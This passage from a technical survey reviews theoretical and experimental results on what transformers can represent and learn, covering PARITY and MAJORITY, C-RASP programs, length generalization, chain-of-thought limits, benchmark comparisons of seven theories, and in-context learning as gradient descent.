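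The main theorem assumes ε = 0, where magnification has no upper limit. Layer normalization then magnifies strongly only if the entries of a vector are almost equal. With random weights, all *D* entries rarely come that close together, so for any particular long string strong magnification is very unlikely. Kövér and colleagues conclude that a random transformer with *L* layers has, with probability one, at least

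N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5)

strings of sensitivity 0 at every sufficiently large length *N*. With a width of 128 and four layers, the exponent is about 10.9. PARITY has no strings of sensitivity 0, so the weights that compute it at every length have zero volume.

FIRST has no such strings either, because changing the first bit always changes the answer. So the theorem also rules out FIRST, even though FIRST's average sensitivity is only 1 and Hahn and Rofin's bound doesn't constrain it.

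Kövér and colleagues conjecture that MAJORITY, by contrast, takes up positive volume, since nearly all of its long strings have sensitivity 0. This seems to conflict with a lemma in their own proof. The lemma applies to any one string per length, chosen in advance, including one with equally many ones and zeros. In a random transformer wide enough for the theorem to apply, the chosen string almost surely has sensitivity 0 once it is long enough. But under MAJORITY, half of its bits would each change the answer if flipped. The transformers that compute MAJORITY exactly at every length should therefore have zero volume too. This is plausible, because a network that compares the share of ones with 0.5001 instead of 0.5 gets some very long strings wrong.

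If this is right, zero volume can't explain the difference between PARITY and MAJORITY. The room for error at ordinary lengths may be a better explanation. For MAJORITY at length 100, any threshold from 0.50 up to just below 0.51 classifies every string correctly.

### From random weights to trained ones

Kövér and colleagues ran experiments on strings of length 100. They drew random transformers with two to six layers under four common schemes for setting initial weights. In almost all of these transformers, nearly every string had a sensitivity at or near 0, whereas a random table of answers would have an average sensitivity of 50. They then trained models on 10,000 strings per function. The models learned MAJORITY and FIRST perfectly but failed on PARITY.

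The success on FIRST is consistent with the theorem, which applies only from some unknown length onwards. But it shows that a function can have zero volume in this sense and still be easy to learn at the lengths people use.

Kövér and colleagues argue that the bias at initialization should carry over to training. If training worked like Bayesian updating, with random weights as the prior, any function with zero probability before training would still have zero probability afterwards. They also cite work linking the volume of weights that compute the target function to how well a network that fits its data generalizes. But gradient descent isn't Bayesian updating. It follows the slope of the loss and regularly reaches weights that nobody would find by chance, such as those of a working language model. A small volume therefore matters mainly if no slope leads to the solution, and the theorem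 doesn't cover slopes.

A small change to the architecture removes the difficulty for FIRST. Chiang and Cholak found that transformers trained on FIRST can fail on longer strings, because the first position's share of attention shrinks as the string grows. If that position has a score of 5 and all others have 0, it receives 60 percent of the attention among 100 positions but only 1.5 percent among 10,000. Multiplying all scores by log *n* keeps the share close to 100 percent. The same change improved length generalization in machine translation. The theorem of Kövér and colleagues assumes that scores stay bounded as the input grows, so it doesn't apply to the modified network.

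### When no small part of the input helps

Sensitivity doesn't explain every failure. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Emmanuel Abbe, Samy Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure called *globality*. It is the smallest number of tokens you must look at together to learn more than a negligible amount about the answer, if you already know how often each token occurs in the input.

The main example is a list of links in random order, such as a→b, e→f, c→a, d→e, b→c, f→d. The links form either one large cycle or two cycles of half the length, and the model has to determine which. The links above form two cycles of three. Every letter occurs twice in both cases, so counting tokens doesn't help. Any two links are equally likely in both cases, so the model must combine at least three to learn anything about the answer. For two cycles of length *n*, it must combine *n* links.

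Gradient descent usually improves a model by picking up weak partial clues first. In a task with high globality, small sets of tokens give no such clues, so the loss stays nearly flat until the model happens to combine enough tokens. Abbe and colleagues argue, from experiments and a proof under additional assumptions, that transformers can't learn such tasks efficiently. Yet a transformer whose number of layers is proportional to log *n* can represent this task, using the same pointer doubling that solves k-hop lookup.

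Globality can't explain the failure on PARITY. The number of ones already determines the answer, so PARITY's globality is zero.

Written steps help only if they break the problem up. Abbe and colleagues found that a model can overcome the barrier when it is trained on intermediate steps that each depend on a few tokens, but not when it is only given space to write. For the cycles, a model can follow the links from one letter and write down each letter it reaches.

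### Programs that count

Fitting the training data is one problem and getting longer inputs right is another. For the second, the most successful predictor so far is whether a short counting program exists for the task. The language for these programs is C-RASP, whose programs can be compiled into transformers with soft attention and a causal mask. A program may count the earlier positions where some condition holds, add, subtract and compare counts, and combine yes-or-no results with AND and NOT. This one computes MAJORITY:

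ones(i) := the number of positions j ≤ i that hold a 1

zeros(i) := the number of positions j ≤ i that hold a 0

not-more(i) := ones(i) ≤ zeros(i)

answer(i) := NOT not-more(i)

| Input | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ones | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| zeros | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| answer | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |

The result at the last position is the program's answer. The same four lines work for inputs of every length. PARITY has no such program, because C-RASP can't take remainders and no fixed number of counts and comparisons can replace that operation.

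*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Xinting Huang and colleagues, 2024) connects C-RASP to learning. It studies an idealized learner that sees every input up to length *n* and picks the simplest transformer that fits them all. Attention in these transformers may depend on how far apart two positions are, but only up to a limited distance. If a C-RASP program exists for the task, then once *n* is large enough, the learner also gets longer inputs right. Real training doesn't work this way, but the prediction held up well in experiments. C-RASP was a much better predictor than circuit classes of which languages trained models extend to longer strings. It was also a better predictor than dot-depth, a standard measure of how complex a regular language is, since models succeeded on a language of dot-depth 12 and failed on one of dot-depth 2.

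*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) gives a polynomial-time procedure that decides whether a regular language has a C-RASP program. In its experiments, models generalized to much longer strings on languages that have such a program, while accuracy on the other languages collapsed soon after the training length. Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories more broadly.

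The guarantee gives no bound on how long the training strings have to be. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no algorithm can compute a sufficient length from the size of a C-RASP program. Such an algorithm would let us decide whether two C-RASP programs always agree, by running both on all strings up to that length, but this problem is undecidable. The required length therefore grows faster with program size than any computable function.

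Length generalization is easier to guarantee for narrower classes. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) shows that, for a restricted class of programs with *K* heads and numbers of precision *T*, the sufficient training length is at most about *T* raised to a multiple of *K*. For a fragment equivalent to transformers with very low precision, the bound is exponential. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) works directly with transformers and bounds the length and number of training strings together. According to its subtitle, a few long strings can be better than many short ones.

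### A ceiling for written reasoning

Transformers can represent every problem in P if they can write polynomially many tokens, and they are Turing-complete if the number of tokens is unlimited. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) asked how much of this ability remains when the model must also generalize to chains of thought longer than those it was trained on.

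They use the idealized learner of Huang and colleagues, with a fixed finite vocabulary and standard positional encodings, and let a C-RASP program choose each written token. They prove that any yes-or-no problem that such a program solves with a chain of thought is in TC0. For a problem outside TC0, there are infinitely many training lengths for which the learner gets some chains wrong at a longer test length. If TC0 ≠ NC1, this applies to tracking five objects and to evaluating Boolean formulas.

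This doesn't contradict Turing completeness, because suitable weights exist even though the idealized learner doesn't settle on them. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction needs exact position arithmetic and hard attention to find the symbol last written to a tape cell. A C-RASP program can't look up arbitrary positions or pick out the most recent of several matching entries.

Kraus and colleagues get around both obstacles by changing what the model writes. First, each cell of the tape gets a unique name, called a signpost token, so the model can find the cell by matching names. Second, the model records only changes to a cell's value. If a cell starts at 0 and its record reads "0 to 1, 1 to 0, 0 to 1", there are two changes to 1 and one to 0, so counting is enough to determine that the cell now holds 1. If the model recorded plain values, such as 1, 0, 0, 1, counting wouldn't show which came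 last. With these two changes, the idealized learner can learn to simulate any Turing machine, using a chain whose length is proportional to the machine's running time plus the input length. The vocabulary has to grow with the problem, though a model with a context of *N* tokens never needs more than about *N*/2 names.

The format matters even for PARITY. To write a chain of running parities, the model must find the next input bit at each step. In the alternative format, the model writes "even, odd, even, odd …" until it has written one more token than there are ones in the input, and the last token is the answer. For 1 0 1 1 0, it writes four tokens and ends on "odd". At each step, the model only has to compare two counts and look at the token it has just written.

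Kraus and colleagues trained six-layer transformers with 25 million parameters on problems up to length 30. On PARITY, the alternating format worked up to length 60, while the ordinary format failed. When the task was to track five objects, signposts let the models succeed at up to about 1.7 times the training length, and recording changes as well extended this further. These figures come from the best three of several training runs, so they show what is possible with these formats, not how a typical run performs.

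The theorem doesn't specify how much longer than the training chains the test chains must be before the learner fails, and it doesn't cover gradient descent. Wei (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization*, applies it to language. Interpreting nested sentences built from "both … and", "either … or" and "it is not the case that" amounts to evaluating Boolean formulas, so Wei concludes that, if TC0 ≠ NC1, a pure transformer can't learn to interpret new sentence structures in general. That conclusion holds only for this learner and for nesting of unlimited depth. Wei also uses the argument to explain why transformers reach 40.6 percent on a test of unfamiliar structures, where systems with built-in grammatical knowledge reach 70.8 percent. But that test nests at most 12 levels deep, which a transformer with a few dozen layers could represent by handling one level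 at a time, so those errors need a different explanation.

### When training provably succeeds

A few proofs show gradient descent finding an algorithm, and in each the training data matters as much as the architecture. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) study the task of deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph. The input is a table with a 1 for each pair of neighboring points and for each point paired with itself. Multiplying *k* copies of this table together shows which pairs are at most *k* steps apart. Each attention layer in a simplified transformer can multiply three copies of the table it receives, so *L* layers can find connections up to 3^L steps long. With nonnegative weights, this is also the maximum.

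Ordinary two-layer transformers trained on random graphs with 20 points did almost perfectly on new random graphs. But when a graph consisted of two separate chains of ten points, they almost never got the whole graph right, even though its paths have at most nine steps, which two layers of the simplified model can handle. The models had learned a shortcut, treating points with many neighbors as probably connected.

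Ye and colleagues explain this by splitting the simplified model's weights into two parts, one that multiplies tables and a shortcut that uses only the number of neighbors. The first part can't detect a connection between two points if the path between them is longer than 3^L steps. Only the shortcut reduces the error on such pairs, so training on them strengthens it, while training on graphs with short enough paths weakens it. When the graphs with longer paths were removed from the training data, both the simplified and the ordinary transformers learned the real algorithm. The split assumes that the weights treat all points alike, which Ye and colleagues found to be nearly true after training.

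In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) study a harder task, with proofs checked in Lean. The model searches a directed graph for a target by writing down each point it visits. In depth-first search, it moves to an unvisited neighbor if it can and otherwise returns to the point it came from. Two attention heads in the second layer are enough for this. One finds the current point's neighbors and cancels those already in the text. The other gives a lower score to the point the model came from, so the model goes back only when it has no unvisited neighbors left.

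Ma and Sojoudi prove that gradient descent with infinitely small steps learns this behavior from a training set containing only one small graph, with its points renamed in every possible way. They also prove that the error goes to zero on all graphs with the same number of points. In an experiment with 16 points, the trained model eventually chose a correct move in all 64,325 situations from 300 random graphs.

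However, the proof leaves little to be learned, because it fixes the first layer and the parts of the second layer that determine what each head writes. Training adjusts only the matrices that determine where the two heads attend, starting from small values with a particular symmetric pattern. If the starting values are completely uniform, the head for going back may never become active. The result also covers only graphs of the size used in training.

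Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026), in *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity*, make weaker assumptions about the weights but replace gradient descent with a learner that draws random weights until a network fits all the training examples. If a short C-RASP program for the task exists, a small part of a large network can run it, and most of the other weights can take any value. The number of weights that must have particular values then grows with depth times width, rather than depth times width squared, and so does the number of examples needed for a given error rate.

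One of the paper's examples is a seven-operation program that checks whether brackets match. For a seven-layer network of width 512 with 16-bit weights and an error rate of 1 percent, the paper's formula gives roughly 370 million training examples, ignoring an unspecified constant. That is a lot for matching brackets, but the main obstacle is the number of guesses, because the argument guarantees success only after something like 2^(5 million) of them.

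The same kind of counting argument should work for PARITY up to any fixed length, since Chiang and Cholak's transformer needs only two layers and a width of nine. If so, a few hundred million examples would be enough to identify PARITY, and the difficulty is finding the weights. This is consistent with the experiments of Altabaa and colleagues, whose models couldn't fit the PARITY examples they were trained on.

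## How well do the theories predict what trained models can do?

Theories of transformers often make conflicting predictions about the same task. For example, the constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits of AC0 can't compute MAJORITY, but a C-RASP program can. Altabaa and colleagues worked out what seven theories predict for 19 tasks, proving several missing results themselves, and then tested the predictions on transformers. No theory's predictions were all correct. Predictions that a task is hard were correct much more often than predictions that a task is easy.

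### What the seven theories assume

| Theory | Attention | Computation at each position | A task is easy if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | picks one earlier position | limited | a finite-state machine can do it without counting in cycles, such as odd and even |
| AC0 | picks one position anywhere | limited | polynomial-size circuits of constant depth solve it without majority gates |
| TC0 | soft | limited | polynomial-size circuits of constant depth solve it with majority gates |
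| C-RASP | averages earlier positions equally | limited | one counting program solves it at every length |
| MPC | sends messages between any positions | unlimited | a constant number of message rounds is enough |
| BAPO | picks a few earlier tokens | unlimited | a fixed amount of information about earlier tokens is enough |
| Sensitivity | soft | limited | average sensitivity grows more slowly than the input |

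The meaning of "easy" varies between rows. TC0 and MPC cover everything that a soft-attention transformer of fixed size can represent, and probably more, so "easy" means only that they don't rule the task out. C-RASP programs compile into transformers, so "easy" means that suitable weights exist, but a transformer might still be able to do a task marked "hard". Star-free and AC0 describe transformers with hard attention. Sensitivity concerns training, and BAPO has no proven connection to transformers. A wrong prediction therefore suggests that the theory leaves out something that matters in practice, but it doesn't refute a theorem.

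### BAPO: how much can pass from earlier to later tokens?

Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transmission*, proposed the bounded attention prefix oracle, or BAPO, as a model of information flow under a causal mask. Cut the input at any point into a prefix and a suffix. The part that computes the answer sees the whole suffix, but it receives only two things from the prefix:

- a summary of *a* bits, which can't depend on the suffix
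- at most *b* individual tokens, chosen by a rule that sees the suffix but judges each prefix token separately

Both sides may do unlimited computation. A task is easy if fixed values of *a* and *b* are enough for every cut and every input length.

INDEX needs no summary, only the token at the requested position. PARITY needs a one-bit summary that records whether the prefix has an odd number of ones. MAJORITY needs a longer summary. If we split a 1,000-bit input in half, the prefix may contain anywhere from 0 to 500 ones, and any two of these counts lead to different correct answers for some suffix. The summary must therefore distinguish 501 counts, which takes 9 bits, and this number grows with log *n*. Schnabel and colleagues prove that seeing individual tokens as well doesn't remove this growth, even if *b* grows almost as fast as *n*.

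A transformer's architecture can carry far more than 9 bits, since a single vector can hold tens of thousands, but the hypothesis is that trained language models can pass on only a small amount *accurately*. In tests without reasoning, versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini mostly did well on BAPO-easy tasks, but at length 200 they did no better than guessing on MAJORITY, triple matching and graph reachability. They were also much better at finding one negative hotel review among positive ones than at judging whether most reviews were positive. These results fit the hypothesis only if the limit is very tight, because when a 200-bit input is cut in the middle, the number of ones in the first half fits into 7 bits.

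The assumption of unlimited computation also creates what *Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) calls the input-doubling loophole. If a model first writes out a copy of its input, every cut leaves a complete copy on one side, and that side can then compute anything. In the BAPO model, *n* + 1 written tokens are therefore enough to solve any problem, even an undecidable one. A repaired version requires that a BAPO can also compute the summary.

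### Three experiments

The 19 tasks include MAJORITY, PARITY, INDEX and k-hop lookup, along with binary addition, matching brackets, and questions about graphs. Altabaa and colleagues tested them in three ways:

- **Same size.** They trained four-layer transformers of width 256 and tested them on new inputs of the same size, from 8 to 256.
- **Longer inputs.** They trained on sizes 8 to 32 and tested up to 256, with 27 configurations per task (three model sizes times nine positional encodings).
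- **Pretrained models.** They gave GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash a description of each task and three solved examples, with reasoning switched off and inputs of size 8 to 128.

A task counted as easy if a model reached 90 percent at the largest size, on a scale where the best constant answer scores zero. For a yes-or-no question with equally common answers, that means getting 95 percent right. Most tasks with longer answers, such as binary addition, were scored by plain accuracy, and an answer counted as correct only if every part was right. In the test on longer inputs, a single model had to pass at every size. One success was enough in each experiment, whether from one of five random starts, one configuration or one pretrained model.

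This table shows how many predictions matched the results. The last row gives the score of a rule that simply calls every task hard.

| Theory | Same size | Longer inputs | Pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
| AC0 | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| TC0 | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| C-RASP | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
| MPC | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
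| BAPO | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| Sensitivity | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Always "hard" | 11 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 15 of 17 |

C-RASP did best among the theories that cover all the tasks, and on small transformers it clearly beat the "always hard" rule, which predicts that every task is hard. Sensitivity also did well on longer inputs, but it applies to only six of those tasks. No theory beat the rule on pretrained models, which passed only two of 17 tasks. For those models, a theory's score mostly reflects how many tasks it predicts to be hard.

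In the same-size experiment, 34 of the 40 predictions of "hard" were right, but only 47 of the 83 predictions of "easy" were. This is partly because most of the tasks turned out to be hard. A more basic reason is that a prediction of "easy" is right only if suitable weights exist, training finds them, and the positional encoding suits the task. If any one of these conditions fails, a prediction of "hard" is right. Most of the theories consider only whether suitable weights could exist.

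For the same reason, a correct prediction of "hard" is only weak evidence for the theory's explanation.

### MAJORITY and PARITY

Small transformers succeed on MAJORITY even at eight times the training length. This contradicts Star-free, AC0 and BAPO, none of which lets attention average over the whole input, and it is strong evidence that hard attention is the wrong simplification for tasks that involve counting.

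Star-free, AC0, C-RASP and Sensitivity correctly predicted that trained models would fail on PARITY. The first three do so because the programs or circuits they allow can't compute it. But soft-attention transformers can represent PARITY, and the models failed on much shorter inputs than a problem with length would suggest. Across five runs with 65,536 eight-bit training examples, final accuracy on the training data was between 49.7 and 59.1 percent, hardly better than guessing, even though each run went through all 256 possible strings about 2,000 times.

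Altabaa and colleagues suspect that Sensitivity comes closest to the real cause, because it concerns training. That seems broadly right, but Hahn and Rofin's theorem is about long inputs, and at eight bits it doesn't rule out a robust solution. The result also makes it less likely that short strings explain the partial success of Shaw and colleagues, who trained on up to 20 bits. The architecture and the training recipe probably matter too. In this experiment, Altabaa and colleagues trained every run for 2,048 steps at a constant learning rate.

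### One hop, two hops

C-RASP is the only theory that predicts one-hop lookup is hard. Altabaa and colleagues proved that no C-RASP program can do it, even with a fixed alphabet, because attention in C-RASP can't depend on the current token's query. But small transformers learned one-hop lookup at every size, and in 5 of the 27 configurations they also succeeded on inputs up to size 256.

With two hops, the models succeeded only on inputs of size 8, and with three hops they never succeeded. C-RASP's predictions count as correct in both cases, but its explanation can't be right. If the missing kind of attention were the cause, the models should have failed at one hop too, but they learned it. The other theories that cover this task classify it as easy for any fixed number of hops, since a transformer can chain the lookups, but models evidently have trouble learning to do this in training.

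A second proof shows how much C-RASP loses by averaging all positions equally. Suppose the input lists *L* keys, each with a value of +1 or −1, and then asks for the value of one key. There are 2^L ways to assign the values. A C-RASP program can carry information about the list to the question only through its counts, and *s* counts between 0 and *L* have at most (L + 1)^s combinations. It therefore needs at least

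L / log₂(L + 1)

counts. For about a million keys, that is more than 52,000 counts, while a single soft-attention head can look up the right key in a network of width 22.

In an experiment with 64 keys, transformers with ordinary attention answered every question correctly, while four-layer transformers restricted to equal averaging got only about 55 percent right. The restricted models probably failed because training didn't find a working solution. The theorem doesn't explain the failure, since it requires only 11 counts for 64 keys, and a program with 64 counts exists, which should fit in a width of 256.

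### Finding an edge in a list

Checking whether a particular edge appears in a list of edges is hard by the star-free and C-RASP criteria, even though it seems like a simple lookup. No fixed automaton or counting program can store an ever-growing list until the query comes. Small transformers did fail at this task, at least when the only training signal was whether the final answer was right.

Altabaa and colleagues then labeled each edge in the training data as matching the question or not. With this denser feedback, the models solved the task at every size except 128, where the best run scored 87 percent. One configuration trained on up to 32 edges also handled 256. Altabaa and colleagues conclude that the original failure was one of learning.

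This experiment can't establish that on its own, because it also moved the question in front of the list. The model could then compare each edge with the question while reading the list, which is an easier computation. The pretrained models are better evidence, because at least one of them passed with the question at the end. A transformer can therefore represent the task in the original order for lists of up to 128 edges.

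### Positional encodings

Whether a model succeeds on longer inputs depends strongly on its positional encoding, and none of the nine encodings worked for every task:

| Task | Encoding that worked on longer inputs |
|---|---|
| INDEX, with the requested position among the first 20 | sinusoidal: a fixed pattern for each position, added to the token's vector |
| One-hop lookup | relative: attention depends on the distance between two tokens |
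| Matching brackets of one kind, nested to any depth | none, apart from a start token |

Each of these has a plausible explanation. INDEX requires a numbered position, a lookup requires the token just after an earlier match, and brackets of one kind require only counting. C-RASP's counting program would also suggest the bracket result, but that result rests on a single success, from one of five random starts in one of the 27 configurations.

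The choice of position encoding can change whether a task counts as easy or hard. The same-size experiment used only rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. The bracket models in that experiment succeeded only up to 64 pairs, so the task counted as hard. The test on longer inputs should be harder, but the task counted as easy there because the search included models with no position encoding.

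Most of the seven theories don't address the effect of positional encoding. The basic versions of Star-free and C-RASP assume no positional encoding, while AC0, TC0 and MPC allow any. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) calculates whether a given encoding can produce the attention pattern that a task needs at longer lengths. In tests on 35 combinations of encoding and task, this measure perfectly separated the 6 that worked on longer inputs from the 29 that didn't. The tests covered only tiny transformers and tasks that fit the theory's assumptions, but they suggest that it is possible to predict the effect of an encoding.

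### How much the scores depend on luck and budget

Counting only the best run makes some tasks look easier than they are. The parity of two or three hidden positions was classed as easy, even though at most one of 25 runs succeeded at each size from 64 upwards. MAJORITY may also look less easy if we average over runs. *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (2026) trained small transformers on MAJORITY from 20 random starts and tested them at about ten times the training length. Average accuracy was between 84 and 91 percent, depending on the training length. That is well above chance, but below the roughly 95 percent that Altabaa and colleagues required of their best run.

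The limited training budget may make some tasks look harder than they are. Models learned to combine two or three requested bits with AND or OR only up to sizes between 16 and 64, but they got better with more data. Results on binary addition also improved with more data, and varied widely between random starts. Both tasks might count as easy with larger models or longer training.

The choice of tasks also affects how the theories compare. Four of the 19 rows concern brackets and three concern k-hop lookup, so one strength or weakness of a theory can count several times. C-RASP's lead depends partly on two- and three-hop lookup, where its predictions were correct but the reason behind them was wrong.

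### Pretrained models fail at different tasks

Pretrained models passed the edge task, which small transformers couldn't learn without extra help, but failed at MAJORITY and INDEX as the inputs got longer. Their size and general ability evidently didn't make up for the lack of training on these tasks. Altabaa and colleagues suggest tokenization, training data and learning many tasks at once as possible reasons. The result comes from five models and one style of prompt, and later frontier models may do better when they answer immediately.

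The result on INDEX is surprising because Schnabel and colleagues had found that language models solve it easily. The two studies used different models, prompts and passing marks, which may explain the difference.

The failure at one-hop lookup is surprising too, since researchers have found induction heads in many pretrained models. The test used an alphabet of only four letters, so in a sequence of 128 the current letter has usually appeared about 30 times before, and the model must find the most recent occurrence. *Born a Transformer – Always a Transformer?* (2025) found that pretraining strengthens induction circuits but doesn't overcome the difficulty of retrieval when there are several matches, and this difficulty may explain the failure.

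For pretrained models, all six of BAPO's "hard" predictions were right, including the one for MAJORITY, but only two of its eleven "easy" predictions were. Schnabel and colleagues had warned that a model may still fail on a BAPO-easy task for other reasons. Even the correct prediction for MAJORITY doesn't show that information fails to get through the model.

Studies of counting suggest a different explanation. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on counting lists of 3 to 15 items. When a model answered wrongly, a linear probe (a simple formula fitted to the model's internal vectors) still recovered the correct count in 85 to 96 percent of cases. Some models often replaced an odd count with a nearby even one, while Llama tended to count too low.

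*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) traced similar errors in three small Llama and Qwen models to feed-forward blocks near the end of the network, which replaced the right count with a wrong one. Switching off the main block changed the wrong answer.

If pretrained models fail at MAJORITY in the same way, BAPO predicts the failure correctly but explains it wrongly, because the count would reach the last position and then be lost. It is far from certain that they do fail this way. Longer lists make longer prompts, so the probes may partly have picked up prompt length, but in MAJORITY the length doesn't reveal the number of ones.

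### What changed when GPT-5 could reason

Altabaa and colleagues also gave GPT-5 the same prompts with medium reasoning effort, and it then passed most of the tasks up to size 128. The exceptions were brackets, binary addition, and checking whether three requested bits are all 1. The bracket failures probably come from the answer format, which required a list of every legal next symbol after each bracket. In binary addition, GPT-5 ran out of tokens on 3 to 25 percent of answers, depending on the format, but excluding these wouldn't have changed the result.

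This doesn't contradict the seven theories, since their predictions concern a single forward pass. Tomlinson and colleagues extended BAPO to written reasoning and proved that, with a fixed amount of information flow per token, MAJORITY, triple matching and graph reachability require a number of written tokens that grows at least in proportion to input length. GPT-5.2's token use grew roughly as predicted, and its accuracy fell substantially when its reasoning budget was too small. But a model that works through its input item by item would show the same growth, so the match is only weak evidence of a limit on information flow.

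Reasoning also has limits on long inputs. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) tested models on counting up to 20 target items scattered through texts of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens. Turning reasoning on raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points across 12 comparisons, but accuracy still dropped when a long text contained many targets. Errors in individual steps add up. If a model has a 1 percent chance of missing each target, it finds all 20 only about 82 percent of the time.

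## Does a proof that a transformer can run an algorithm show that a trained model runs it?

A proof that a transformer can run an algorithm does not show that a trained model runs it, because several algorithms can compute the same function and training may find weights very different from those in the proof. In-context learning is a good test case because researchers have written down weights for several learning algorithms and then looked for those algorithms in trained models. For example, the universal approximation theorem for in-context learning uses a transformer that solves a Lasso problem, but many other methods would also fit the in-context examples.

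### One attention layer can take one step of gradient descent

Suppose the context contains pairs (x, y), followed by a new x whose y the model has to predict. A standard approach is to fit a line y = wx to the examples. Gradient descent starts from some value of *w* and repeatedly moves it in the direction that reduces the error. For *N* examples, let the error be the sum of all (wxᵢ − yᵢ)², divided by 2N. One step of size η from w = 0 then gives

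w = (η/N) · (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + …)

so the prediction for a query *q* is

wq = (η/N) · ((x₁q)y₁ + (x₂q)y₂ + …)

The second formula has the form of linear attention, which is attention without the softmax. Each example contributes its label yᵢ, weighted by the product of xᵢ and *q*. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) gives explicit weights for this computation. Each example's token holds the pair (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the last token holds (q, 0). Keys and queries copy *x*, values copy −*y*, and an output matrix multiplies the result by η/N. The same weights work when *x* is a vector, with dot products in place of products.

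Take the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query 3 and a step size of 0.4:

| Example | Score (x times 3) | Value (−y) | Score times value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 3 | −2 | −6 |
| (2, 4) | 6 | −4 | −24 |

The sum is −30. Multiplying by η/N = 0.2 gives −6, and the output layer flips the sign, so the prediction is 6. Ordinary gradient descent gives the same result, because w = 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2 and 2 × 3 = 6.

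The minus sign is there because the layer updates the examples too. It subtracts the new line's prediction from each label, so a second layer can take the next step using what is left. Here w = 2 fits both examples exactly, so both stored labels become 0.

Least squares, which finds the best-fitting line directly, also predicts 6, since w = (2 + 8)/(1 + 4) = 2. So we can't tell from this output which of the two algorithms produced it. They agree here only because a step size of 0.4 happens to reach the best fit in one step. If we replace the second pair with (3, 6) and keep the same weights, the gradient step gives w = 0.2 × (2 + 18) = 4 and predicts 12, while least squares still predicts 6.

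The formula also fits what statisticians call kernel smoothing, since it sums the labels, weighting each by how well its *x* matches the query. Von Oswald and colleagues point this out, but they argue that this description is too narrow for deeper networks, which can take several gradient steps in a row.

### What training finds in small linear networks

To find out whether training produces these weights, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on random regression problems, each with ten examples and ten-dimensional inputs. The trained layer's predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient step with the best step size. A different algorithm could have produced the same predictions, so the researchers ran three more tests.

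They first compared the weights. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights matched the constructed ones, and a network with the average of the two sets had the same error. They then tested inputs from outside the training range, and the trained layer's error grew just as gradient descent's did. Finally, they applied the layer 50 times in a row, although they had trained it to be applied only once. When they scaled down each update by the same factor for both methods, both errors fell along the same curve.

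This is very strong evidence, but such a small network could have learned few other algorithms. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that a single layer of linear attention can't do better than one gradient step, so it isn't surprising that successful training produces that algorithm.

The evidence is weaker for deeper networks. Two-layer networks that used the same weights in both layers did better than two steps of gradient descent. They matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step, which speeds up progress when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. For networks with five layers, each with its own weights, reproducing the predictions required tuning ten numbers in this variant, and averaging the trained and constructed weights now increased the error.

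Softmax causes another difficulty. For small scores *s*, exp(s) is about 1 + s, so every example gets some weight even if its score is zero. A single softmax head could not match gradient descent, but a second head can subtract the unwanted constant. Von Oswald and colleagues found this cancellation in the trained weights, though the network still had trouble reaching the same error.

In one case, the proof is about training itself. *Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method* (Wu, Zhang and Cao, 2026) proves that a looped layer of linear attention learns the power method when trained to find the direction in which a set of vectors is most spread out. The power method starts with a random direction, multiplies it by the matrix *XX*ᵀ (where the columns of *X* are the vectors), rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. The training objective depends only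 on the answer, which other algorithms could also produce.

However, training has a narrow choice here as well, because only two numbers, *v* and *w*, ever change from the starting weights that Wu and colleagues use. Each pass through the layer computes a + vw·XXᵀa and rescales it. As training increases *vw*, the first term matters less, and the pass gets closer to a step of the power method. The theorem shows only that training selects an algorithm from this small family, which is a much weaker result than showing that it selects one from everything a transformer can represent.

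### Matching outputs in larger networks

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a standard transformer with 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters on linear functions of 20 variables, using a new random function for each prompt. With 40 examples in the context, the model's normalized squared error was 0.0006, close to that of least squares, which is exact once it has 20 examples.

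The model must compute something from the examples rather than choose from a memorized list of functions. It saw 32 million functions in training, but even the best match among these would have given an error of about 0.2. These tests covered only inputs and outputs, though, so they can't distinguish taking many gradient steps from solving the least-squares equations directly, since both lead to the same answer.

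Garg and colleagues also used the same method to train transformers to learn small decision trees from 100 examples. The standard tree-learning algorithms in their comparison did much worse. So the outputs ruled out the obvious candidates for the algorithm the transformers were running, but didn't show which one they were running instead.

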